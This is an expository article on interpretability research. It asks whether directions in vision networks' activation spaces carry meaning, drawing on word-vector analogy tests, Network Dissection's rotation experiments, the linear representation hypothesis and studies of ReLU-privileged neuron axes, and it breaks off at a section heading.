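# Do directions in a vision network's activation space carry meaning? Evidence from neuron arithmetic and interpolation

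## What would it mean for a direction in activation space to carry meaning?

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and produces an output, such as a label for the object in the picture. It is made of layers of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number for a given image, called its activation. A layer of 500 neurons therefore turns each image into a list of 500 numbers. This list is a vector, or equivalently a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. This space is the layer's activation space.

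The simplest way to study a layer is to find what kind of image makes each neuron respond. But if we treat the layer as a space with one axis per neuron, it has many more directions than axes, and some of those might carry meaning instead. Work on language gave people reason to hope so, because some language networks learn word vectors in which king − man + woman is closest to queen. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, tried something similar on a vision network by adding neurons together and interpolating between them, and ended with the admission that "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

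Whether a direction in activation space is meaningful depends on what "meaningful" requires, and researchers have used the word for several claims that are easy to confuse.

### From an image to a vector

GoogLeNet, the network in the 2017 article, is a convolutional network. A neuron in such a network is a learned filter, a small pattern of weights that the network applies at every position in the image, so each filter produces a grid of numbers. Many writers call the filter a channel and use "neuron" only for the filter at a single position, but using "neuron" for the whole channel is also common. To get one vector per image, a researcher can take each filter's value at one position or average its values over all positions. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, average over positions for the convolutional networks among the 46 vision models they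 study.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and some image gives activations of 3 and 1. The image sits at the point (3, 1). A direction is a vector of length one, which amounts to a fixed recipe for weighting the neurons. The diagonal direction that weights both neurons equally is (1, 1)/√2, where the √2 keeps the length at one. To find out how far the image lies along this direction, multiply each activation by its weight and add:

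(3 × 1 + 1 × 1)/√2 = 4/√2 ≈ 2.83

An image's score along a direction is the projection of its activation vector onto that direction. An image that activates two neurons at 3 and 1 scores 3 along the first neuron's axis, 1 along the second's, and about 2.83 along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. Along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, it scores about 1.41. The two diagonal scores together determine both activations, but one alone is not enough. Images at (2, 2) and (4, 0) also score 2.83 along the first diagonal, so a high score there shows that the weighted sum of the activations is high, but not which neurons made it high.

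Arithmetically, a neuron axis is just the direction (1, 0) or (0, 1), with no special standing. Whether the network treats it differently from other directions depends on the architecture, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of small artificial networks. A convolutional layer passes each neuron's activation separately through a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This singles out the neuron axes and may encourage the network to align what it represents with single neurons. Word vectors have no such privileged axes. Applying a random invertible linear transformation to all the word vectors, and undoing it in the weights that read them, would produce a model that behaves identically but has completely different axes. It is therefore sensible to ask whether a vision neuron means anything, but there is no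 reason to expect a single coordinate of a word vector to have a meaning.

### Finding out what a direction responds to

A projection is only a number, and there are two basic ways to connect it to images. One is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, rank them by their score along the direction, and look at the highest-scoring ones, called the top-activating images. The other, feature visualization, starts with an image of random noise, calculates how each pixel would have to change to raise the score, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats. The same procedure works for a single neuron or a combination of neurons, because any direction's score is a weighted sum of activations. Without further constraints, it produces a picture full of high-frequency noise that strongly activates the network but resembles no photograph. Practitioners therefore penalise noise, or they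 jitter, rotate and rescale the picture between steps so that only patterns robust to these changes remain.

The two methods have different weaknesses. Photographs contain things that tend to occur together, and an optimised picture can help separate what causes a high score from what merely accompanies it. But optimisation usually yields one extreme example, while a collection of photographs shows the variety of things that score highly, moderately or barely at all. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron whose optimised picture looks like the tops of dogs' heads, eyes included. When the optimiser had to produce several different pictures, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron was responding to fur texture instead. The photographs broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur. Both methods end with a person looking at pictures and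 deciding what they have in common.

### Word arithmetic as an exact test

Word vectors came with a stricter standard. Word2vec is a pair of simple networks that learn a vector for each word by predicting words from their neighbours in text. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), who introduced it in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, turned the king and queen observation into an exam with right and wrong answers. Take the question "what is to small as biggest is to big?" The procedure computes

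vector(biggest) − vector(big) + vector(small)

and then searches the vocabulary for the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result, leaving out the three words in the question. Only an exact match with the expected word counts, and a synonym is a mistake. The exam has 8,869 semantic questions, about capitals, currencies and family relations for instance, and 10,675 syntactic ones about things like plurals and tenses. In a comparison on equal training data, the better of the two word2vec networks on semantic questions got 55% of those right and 59% of the syntactic ones. A year later Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, fitted vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other and reached 75% on the whole exam.

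This apparent evidence that relations between words are directions held up badly on a broader test. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. They trained their own GloVe vectors, which scored 80.4% on the 2013 test and 28.5% on BATS. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compare the original 75% with the BATS score of under 30%, but the figures from Gladkova and colleagues are a cleaner comparison because both come from the same vectors. Much of the gap comes from differences in the questions. Two categories about countries and their capitals make up 56.72% of the semantic questions in the 2013 test, and questions about capitals are easy.

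Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) went on to ask, in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, whether the failures meant that the vectors lacked the information. They compared the single offset with two alternatives. One averages the offset over many word pairs that share the relation. The other drops the offset, trains a classifier to recognise the right class of answer (capitals, say), and multiplies the classifier's probability by the candidate's similarity to the word in the question. With GloVe vectors on BATS, the accuracies were these:

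| Type of relation | Example | Single offset | Averaged offset | Classifier and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student : students | 59.9% | 68.8% | 74.6% |
| World knowledge | Athens : Greece | 31.5% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Word meaning | sofa : couch | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Word formation | able : unable | 10.2% | 11.2% | 17.0% |

With word2vec vectors, the gain on word formation was much larger, from 11.2% with the single offset to 45.6% with the classifier. So the vectors contained a good deal of information about how words form from other words, but not as one constant offset from each word to its partner.

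The rule that excludes the question's own words from the possible answers is also a little awkward. Drozd and colleagues report Linzen's finding that accuracy drops to about zero without it, because the sum nearly always lands closest to one of the words that went into it. For plurals, Linzen got 70% right by ignoring the offset and picking the nearest neighbour of the singular noun. A correct answer on this test is therefore decent evidence that the offset has roughly the right direction, but much weaker evidence that adding it leads to the right place.

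### Claims that travel under one name

"Linear" can describe at least four properties of a representation, and the word-vector exam mixes them.

In one sense, a direction carries meaning if projecting activations onto it reveals some property of the input. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) defines a property as readable in this way if there is a direction along which every input with the property scores higher than every input without it. A stricter definition requires a linear formula that recovers the property's value with only a small error on each input. Researchers usually test whether a property is readable by training a linear probe, a simple classifier whose only input is the activations.

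Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), singles out two other properties. Under "composition as addition", each feature contributes a vector, and when several features are present the network's activations are the sum of their vectors. (A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not a single neuron corresponds to it.) Under "intensity as scaling", more of a feature makes its vector longer without changing its direction. A formula from Elhage and colleagues expresses both properties, giving the activations as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ for features with strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂. Olah wrote his note partly to correct that earlier paper, which he thought had not clearly distinguished these properties from the idea that every feature occupies a single line. In his view, addition and scaling matter more, and a feature whose values fill a curve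 or a surface can satisfy both.

The last property is that changing a concept shifts activations in a consistent direction. Pairs of inputs can differ in a single concept, such as a clean kitchen and the same kitchen dirty. Sonthalia and colleagues count the concept as directionally linear if the difference in activations lies along the same direction for every such pair, even if its length varies. A stricter form requires the length to be the same too. The king and queen arithmetic relies on the stricter form because it applies the full offset from one pair of words to another.

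It may seem that these properties must stand or fall together. Two invented neurons are enough to show that they don't.

In a two-neuron example, the activations are (0, 0) for a clean kitchen, (1, 0) for a dirty kitchen, (0, 5) for a clean carpet and (1, 9) for a dirty carpet. The first neuron alone separates dirty from clean without error. But dirtying the kitchen shifts the activations by (1, 0) and dirtying the carpet shifts them by (1, 4), and those shifts are about 76 degrees apart. A concept can therefore be perfectly readable without having a common direction of change, which is why Sonthalia and colleagues say a successful probe is not enough for manipulating a concept.

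Dirt can also shift every image by the same vector without a probe being able to detect it reliably. Suppose dirt always adds (1, 0), and clean scenes fall at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) for reasons unrelated to dirt. The dirty versions then fall at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). An image at (1, 0) could be either clean or dirty, and no probe could distinguish the two.

Features can add and scale without being readable. Suppose three features have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and add and scale by construction. If all three are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the result is the same as for an image with none of them. Even one feature alone, at strength 1, produces a score of −0.5 along each of the other two directions. This is a small example of what Elhage and colleagues call superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. They argue that networks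 can use superposition when most features are absent most of the time, because interference then seldom accumulates. Olah considers adding "almost linearly readable" as a third requirement for a linear representation but leaves the question open.

Activations can scale with the strength of each feature without adding when features are combined. Suppose feature A alone gives (s, 0) at strength s and feature B alone gives (0, s), but A suppresses B. The two together then give (s, 0) instead of their sum, (s, s).

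*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) raises a subtler problem with scaling by distinguishing features that encode a value from features that encode whether something is present. If a network stores the cosine of an angle along some direction, projecting onto that direction recovers the cosine. But doubling a stored 0.4 to 0.8 represents a different angle, rather than a more intense version of the same one. Doubling again gives 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle.

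Even where everything is linear, the direction that reads a property can differ from the direction that writes it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a readout and a direction of change are different mathematical objects, which change differently when the activations are expressed in new coordinates. Suppose a property shifts the activations along (1, 1) and the next layer reads it with the weights (1, 1). If we double the first neuron's output and halve the weight that reads it, the network behaves exactly as before, but the shift becomes (2, 1) and the readout becomes (0.5, 1), which are about 37 degrees apart. "The direction" for a property is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which of the two they mean.

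A network may not use a concept that a researcher can read from its activations. Lee and colleagues treat the formation of a representation and its use as logically distinct claims. A probe provides evidence that a representation has formed, but testing whether the network uses it requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes to match. Park and colleagues tried to connect the two in language models. They showed that three statements agree under a suitable way of measuring angles: the pairs differing in a concept share a subspace, a probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can alter it. But Lee and colleagues point out that this theory covers only the model's last layer.

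### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues gave it much of its current popularity, and their case for it rests partly on how networks compute. Most of the work in a layer consists of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. If the feature is stored in a more complicated way, the network may need several layers to recover it. Linear representations are likely because they are easy for the next layer to read, but this doesn't show that networks represent every feature linearly.

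Writers differ on how much the hypothesis asserts. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak form, that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all or the vast majority this way. He considers the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because methods that look for directions will find them, and finding more features that lie along directions is little evidence about the features researchers have not found.

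Lee and colleagues state the strong form as a claim about all features, so one clear exception refutes it. They list several, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A handful of exceptions would not refute Smith's "vast majority" claim. If Olah is right that the idea of one line per feature is separate from addition and scaling, a circle counts more against the former than the latter.

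The weak form has the opposite problem, because hardly anything could refute it. If a feature turns out not to lie along a direction, a defender can always reply that it was never one of the "some" features the claim covers. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers containing the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify a method. The result of a test can also depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello, in which linear probes could tell black stones from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time but could tell the current player's stones from the opponent's 99% of the time.

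They propose replacing the general question with a specific one that names the model, the place inside it, the feature, the set of inputs and the acceptable error. For a vision network, a specific claim would be that some weighted sum of neurons in a given layer predicts the presence of fur, to within a stated error, over a given collection of photographs. This claim can turn out to be false, and it is much narrower than saying that the layer has a fur direction.

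## Are single neurons more meaningful than random directions?

Finding a direction that seems to stand for fur is only interesting if most directions don't seem to stand for anything. Researchers therefore need a baseline, usually random directions, and single neurons were the natural first candidates to compare with it. If neurons pass a test for meaning more often than random directions do, training has probably made the neuron axes special. If both pass equally often, either meaning is spread through the whole space or the test is too easy.

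The two best-known comparisons date from 2013 and 2017 and gave opposite answers, largely because they used very different tests.

### Judging by the top images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared neurons with random directions in two vision networks. One was a small convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The other was AlexNet, a larger network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. For a given neuron, they searched a set of images that the network had not trained on for the ones that activated it most:

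x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, over all images x in the held-out set

Here φ(x) is the vector of activations for image x, eᵢ is the axis of neuron i, and the angle brackets denote the projection of φ(x) onto eᵢ. They then replaced eᵢ with a random direction v and searched again.

The top images had something in common for both neurons and random directions. Szegedy and colleagues described one MNIST neuron, whose top images were 0s, 5s and 6s, as sensitive to a "lower round stroke". The top images for one random direction were a row of 2s, which they described as "lower left loop". The top photographs for AlexNet's neurons and random directions also seemed related. They concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

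This is good evidence that random directions can look meaningful, but very little evidence that they look meaningful as often as neurons do. The paper shows a few example rows and doesn't report how many neurons or directions had no obvious theme. Nobody rated the rows without knowing which came from neurons and which from random directions. The descriptions are also flexible. One MNIST neuron supposedly responds to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and with descriptions that loose, almost any ten digits would share something. Szegedy and colleagues themselves warned that top images do not explain how a layer behaves on the rest of its inputs.

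### Counting concepts

Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the person looking at pictures with a fixed list of concepts and a score. The list came from Broden, a dataset they assembled from existing collections of labelled images. It covers 1,197 concepts, which include objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so the dataset records where in a picture the lamp is, as well as the fact that there is one. They scored each neuron as follows:

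1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the labelled image, and mark the regions above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled with the concept by the area that is either marked or labelled, adding up over the whole dataset.

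The result, called intersection over union, is 1 if the marked regions match the concept exactly and 0 if they never overlap it. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04, and kept only the highest-scoring concept if several passed. They summarised a layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts its neurons detected.

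A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and the two overlap on 100. Together they cover 2,400 pixels, so the score is 100/2,400, or about 0.042. The neuron counts as a lamp detector even though 90% of what it marks is not a lamp. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not how networks rank.

Human raters also checked the automatic labels. In AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer, one group had found 194 of the 256 neurons interpretable. For these neurons, a second group accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the labels that people had written. Raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer, but the main experiment used the fifth.

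That experiment tested Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion. If most directions are about as meaningful as neurons, replacing the neuron axes with random ones should change which concepts a layer detects but not how many. Bau and colleagues took the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, and multiplied its activation vectors by a random rotation matrix Q. A rotation preserves the distances between images but makes each new axis a mixture of all 256 neurons. They then scored the new axes the same way as the neurons.

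The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations, using fractional powers Q^α with α between 0 and 1, also reduced the number, and larger rotations reduced it more.

The rotation did not make the layer less useful for classifying images. If the layer's output is f(x) and the rest of the network is g, the rotated output is r = Qf(x). The transpose Qᵀ reverses the rotation, so g(Qᵀr) gives exactly the same answers as the original network. In a longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to use rotated activations without being given Qᵀ. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

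So two versions of a layer can hold the same information and be equally useful to the network, while one has axes that match human concepts far more often. This is strong evidence against treating neurons as no different from random directions. But the 80% figure doesn't show that random directions are 80% less meaningful. A direction whose best score falls from 0.045 to 0.035 drops out of the count, and two directions that detect the same concept count once. The count also leaves out any response, by a neuron or a random direction, to something that Broden has no label for.

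### Did the result depend on the rotation?

The original paper describes a single random rotation, so Bau and colleagues may have happened to draw an unrepresentative one. Crosley and Goo raised this objection in course slides also titled *Network Dissection*. Their example was a 90-degree turn between two axes, which roughly swaps two neurons and should leave the count about the same. They argued that the test needed many rotations, with a mean and a standard deviation.

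The request was fair, but a random rotation in 256 dimensions is extremely unlikely to look like their example. A random direction of length one gives each neuron a weight of around 1/√256, or about 0.06, and even its largest weight is usually only about 0.2. Almost every random rotation therefore mixes the neurons thoroughly. Zhou and colleagues settled the question in the journal version by repeating the full rotation 10 times on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on the objects in ImageNet. The number of unique detectors dropped in both networks, and it dropped further in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with.

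The result therefore doesn't depend on an unlucky draw, though all of these rotations were of AlexNet, a fairly old and simple network.

Crosley and Goo also collected the activations for images of a single concept, found the direction along which these varied most, and checked whether it lay close to a neuron axis. One neuron stood out clearly for birds, but none did for trains, and Crosley and Goo called the overall picture mixed. This is compatible with the rotation result, because neurons can match concepts more often than random directions do even if some concepts have no neuron of their own.

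*Feature Visualization*, published later in 2017, reconciled the two sides by reporting that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. This comparison is an informed impression rather than a measurement, because the article gives no figures for either rate and its random directions were hand-picked.

### Why almost any direction can look meaningful

Studying a neuron through its top-activating images requires a baseline for how often a pattern would appear anyway. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, measured this for BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. Each set they assembled held the ten sentences that scored highest for a neuron, the ten that scored highest for a random direction, or ten drawn at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing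 whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Neurons did no better than random directions. At least one annotator found a pattern in about half of the sets of sentences drawn at random rather than by direction, which shows how readily people find patterns when they look for them.

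The patterns also changed with the collection of text. Among questions from the website Quora, one neuron's top sentences were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia, they described dated historical events, and in a collection of novels, people taking things out of bags and pockets. Someone who looked only at the Quora questions would have formed a clear but wrong account of the neuron. Across four collections, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

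Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute some of this to annotator error, but their main explanation is geometric. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. This can happen even if the topic doesn't become steadily more common along that direction. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the farthest sentences in one collection can be a long way from those in another.

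Vision networks also place similar images near one another, so the same explanation could account for much of what Szegedy and colleagues saw. There is another reason to expect random directions to look meaningful in a layer where most neurons are inactive for most images. Suppose a random direction gives a weight of 0.2 to a lamp neuron and 0.1 to a dog neuron, and that both neurons reach an activation of 50 on the photographs that activate them most. Ignoring the other neurons, the lamp photographs score 10 and the dog photographs score 5. The top ten images are all lamps, so the direction looks like a lamp detector because of the weight it gives to the lamp neuron, even though dogs raise its score too.

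Zhou and colleagues found that, after rotation, the images that most strongly activated the best direction for heads looked highly consistent. But over the whole dataset, that direction overlapped less with heads than the best single neuron did. Someone looking only at the top images would have missed the difference.

The same problem affects neurons. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect on the network comes from the images that activate it most. They set the neurons of ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. On average, a neuron's top 15 images accounted for 0.258% of its total effect, the top 100 for 1.522%, and the top 10% for 31.42%. The top 15 images make up only 0.03% of the dataset, so each has between eight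 and nine times the average effect. But nearly all of the neuron's effect comes from images that a researcher looking only at the top 15 would not see.

Those other images can also show something different. For example, one neuron near the end of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng point out that Network Dissection has a similar problem, because it considers only the highest 0.5% of activations. Its rotation test is therefore convincing evidence that neurons match concepts better than random directions do at high activations, but it doesn't show what either responds to at lower activations.

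### Why the axes might be special

As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, a convolutional layer's nonlinear function singles out the neuron axes. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, start with a network that has no such function. Suppose one layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W₁ and the next multiplies the result by W₂. If we rotate the first layer's output with a matrix O, the next layer can absorb the inverse rotation into its weights:

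W₂O⁻¹ · OW₁x = W₂W₁x

The network's output is the same for every rotation O, so its axes are as arbitrary as those of word vectors.

Most vision networks apply a nonlinear function between the two multiplications, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This breaks the symmetry. Take two neurons with values of 3 and −1 before ReLU. ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate (3, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (2.83, 1.41). Both numbers are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (3, −1) again. To reproduce the original network, the next layer would have to replace the second number with zero whenever it was negative and keep it whenever it was positive, and no fixed weighted sum can do that.

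Brown and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to compensate for a rotation of its activations. They took a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation to a layer's values before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained all the layers after it. Accuracy fell significantly and did not recover, and the damage was worse in later layers. When they rotated and froze the layers one after another, the network did about as badly as one whose frozen layers had random, untrained weights.

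This result is compatible with that of Zhou and colleagues, whose retrained network coped with a rotation almost perfectly, because the two studies applied the rotation in different places. Zhou and colleagues rotated activations just before a layer that begins by taking weighted sums, so the layer could learn to undo the rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated the values just before a nonlinearity, so ReLU cut off the wrong parts before the next layer received them. The neuron axes matter because of the nonlinearity, and a rotation that avoids it does not hurt the network's performance.

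None of this explains why the axes should match anything that people recognise. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, whose main finding is that some learned directions are more interpretable than neurons, offer a more formal argument in an appendix. With K neurons, there are 2ᴷ possible combinations of positive and negative signs, and each combination corresponds to one region of the space before ReLU. With three neurons there are eight regions, and ReLU treats them as follows:

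- It leaves the region where all three are positive unchanged.
- It flattens each of the three regions with two positive neurons onto a plane.
- It flattens each of the three regions with one positive neuron onto that neuron's axis.
- It reduces the region where all three are negative to a single point, zero.

(The appendix also gives counts for any number of neurons, but these don't agree with its own three-neuron picture. The number of regions that keep exactly m neurons is the number of ways to choose m neurons from K.)

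When only one neuron in a layer is positive for an image, everything the layer passes on about that image is in that neuron's activation. Klindt and colleagues reasoned that neurons which are often active alone should therefore be more interpretable. They tested this in an early part of a ResNet-50, using an automatic score for how similar a neuron's top five images are to one another. As they predicted, neurons that tended to be active together with the rest of the layer had lower scores.

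The argument is helpful, but it holds only if activity is sparse. If 256 neurons were each positive half the time and independent of one another, an image would almost never leave exactly one active. The test also measures only a correlation, and a score based on five top images has the weakness that Bolukbasi and colleagues identified. The argument does establish that ReLU gives the neuron axes a role that no other direction has. Whether a trained network uses this role to store one recognisable concept per neuron depends on the data and the task.

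The rotation argument may also help explain why BERT's neurons did no better than random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied vectors from the model's residual stream, the main channel that its layers read from and add to. Brown and colleagues note that no obvious operation acts on the residual stream one neuron at a time. The BERT result is therefore weak evidence about a convolutional layer with ReLU, though the warning about top-activating examples applies there too.

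### Do separately trained networks arrive at the same axes?

If the nonlinearity and the task together favour certain axes, then networks that start from different random weights should end up with similar neurons. Comparing such networks can test this without a list of concepts. The comparison tests whether an axis recurs across independently trained networks, whereas Network Dissection tested whether an axis is interpretable. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) separates these two claims.

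A comparison of neurons across networks has to ignore their order. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their outgoing weights, gives an equivalent network (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015, *Convergent Learning*), so there is no reason to expect neuron 12 in one network to match neuron 12 in another. But a comparison that also ignores rotations can't show whether individual neurons match. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) found that the last layers of different convolutional networks are roughly orthogonal transformations of one shared representation. Orthogonal transformations include shuffles of the neurons as well as rotations and reflections, so the result would be the same whether the networks' axes were arbitrary or every neuron in one network had an exact counterpart in the other.

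The measure in *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) can distinguish these cases. For two layers of equal size, it pairs each neuron in one with a neuron in the other so that the average correlation between partners is as high as possible. For layers of different sizes, a neuron can divide its match among several partners, but every neuron in a layer must have the same total weight. This avoids a problem with simply matching each neuron to its best partner. If two small layers have nothing in common and a larger layer contains copies of both, the simpler method rates each small layer as identical to the large one, while soft matching gives a similarity of 50%.

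Khosla and Williams applied the measure to convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and rotated one network of each pair by gradually increasing amounts. The match got steadily worse as the rotation increased, whereas it would have stayed the same if the axes were arbitrary. This happened in early and late layers, for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for two different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks that had learned different sets of classes. The neuron axes of separately trained vision networks therefore agree more than random axes would. Khosla and Williams suggest that nonlinearities such as ReLU might be the reason, but they didn't test this. They also remark that most neurons in these layers have no identifiable meaning, so an axis can recur across networks without standing for a recognisable concept.

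Brown and colleagues studied the same question and were more doubtful. They trained pairs of ResNet20 networks from different starting weights, at widths up to 32 times the standard one, and matched neurons one-to-one across each pair to maximize their correlation. The correlation hardly changed with width and stayed far from perfect, although wider networks might be expected to match better if networks converged on a single best set of axes. More surprisingly, at all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained networks with random weights.

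These findings are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Khosla and Williams compared trained networks with rotated copies of themselves, while Brown and colleagues compared them with untrained networks. Trained neurons can have better counterparts in another network than random mixtures of neurons do, and still have worse counterparts than untrained neurons do. One possible reason untrained neurons match better is that they mostly respond to crude properties such as overall contrast, which would make good counterparts easy to find, while training makes neurons more specialised and varied. Brown and colleagues did not test this explanation. They concluded that the choice of axes matters but that no single choice is required for good performance.

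Copying the first two blocks of one trained network into another, freezing them, and training the rest from new random weights made the two networks' later neurons match much better. So the axes in later layers depend partly on those in earlier layers, and some of the variation between networks may come from which neurons happened to form first.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that two ReLU networks must have the same axes if two conditions hold, meaning that each neuron in one network has a counterpart in the other that is identical apart from a scaling factor. The first condition is that the networks' activations match up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) at two adjacent layers. The second is that the task uses every neuron in the earlier layer, meaning that some inputs push it above zero, others push it below, and the next layer gives it a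 nonzero weight.

The proof relies on the corner in ReLU, which is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it. Each neuron therefore creates a sudden change of slope in the next layer at exactly the inputs where the neuron crosses zero. An affine map can stretch, tilt or shift a graph, but it cannot remove a corner or move it to different inputs. If one network's neurons cross zero where x = 0 and y = 0, and the other's where x = y and x = −y, their corners fall in different places and their next layers cannot match. If the task requires only some of the neurons, the theorem guarantees a match for at least that fraction of them.

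The theorem makes the symmetry-breaking argument precise, but it assumes, among other things, that networks match exactly up to an affine map. Trained networks never do, so Yamins and Nayebi also give an approximate version in which smaller mismatches guarantee that more axes nearly align. Brown and colleagues measured poor matches, which suggests that ordinary networks fall short of the theorem's assumptions, either because their layers agree only loosely or because many of their neurons are unnecessary for the task.

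De Varda and colleagues made the most recent direct measurement, using 12 language models. They paired each neuron in one model with its most correlated neuron in another, then checked the correlation on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is tiny, but the original axes scored higher in all 12 pairs. De Varda and colleagues call these axes partially canonical because they match better than random ones but much worse than the best rotation found in a search. They report that Khosla and colleagues had already found that the axes of vision networks are more aligned across systems than random rotations.

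Some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, have several unrelated meanings. *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Such a neuron may still be much more selective than a random direction in the same layer, which would mix hundreds of neurons.

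## Does adding neurons work like adding word vectors?

If a single neuron can respond to both cats and car bodies, a combination of neurons might be a better unit of meaning. The simplest combination is the sum of two neurons' activations. In GoogLeNet, one neuron responds to black and white images and another to mosaics. *Feature Visualization* shows that optimising an image to raise the sum of their activations produces a black and white mosaic, and compares this to arithmetic on word2vec's word vectors.

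The example suggests neurons combine much as words do, but the article shows only selected pairs and doesn't report how many others failed to make sense. Adding neurons is also a different operation from adding word vectors, and its failures are much harder to see.

### A word sum can miss

Plain addition also works on word vectors, without the subtraction used in king − man + woman. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), a follow-up to the first word2vec paper, lists the words nearest to five such sums. Czech + currency gives "koruna", and Vietnam + capital gives "Hanoi". Russian + river gives "Moscow", with "Volga River" in second place.

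Moscow is clearly the wrong answer. We can check this because the sum is a point in the space, and the answer is the nearest word in a vocabulary fixed in advance. Five examples don't give a success rate either, but the word2vec test applied the same kind of check to thousands of questions, and word vectors got many of them wrong.

Word2vec's training also gives a reason why adding word vectors should work. The model learns by predicting neighbouring words, so a vector's values are related to the logarithms of those words' probabilities, and adding vectors roughly multiplies the probabilities. For example, if "Volga" has a probability of 0.01 near "Russian" and 0.02 near "river", while "Kremlin" has 0.03 and 0.0001, the products are 0.0002 for "Volga" and 0.000003 for "Kremlin". The sum works like "and" because a word needs to be likely near both "Russian" and "river" to get a high product.

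Adding neurons doesn't work like adding word vectors. If two neurons have activations a(x) and b(x) on an image x, the optimiser searches for the image that maximises a(x) + b(x). An image with activations of 50 and 0 scores higher than one with 24 and 24, so the sum works more like "or" than "and". The optimiser will also return an image for any pair of neurons, however unrelated, and there is no fixed list of answers to check it against. Someone has to judge whether the image looks like a combination, usually while knowing what both neurons respond to.

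Adding neurons also differs from adding word vectors because it combines two ways of reading the activations, whereas a word sum combines the representations of two inputs. The closest visual equivalent of a word sum would be to add the activation vectors of two images and look for a third image near the result.

### One neuron can take over

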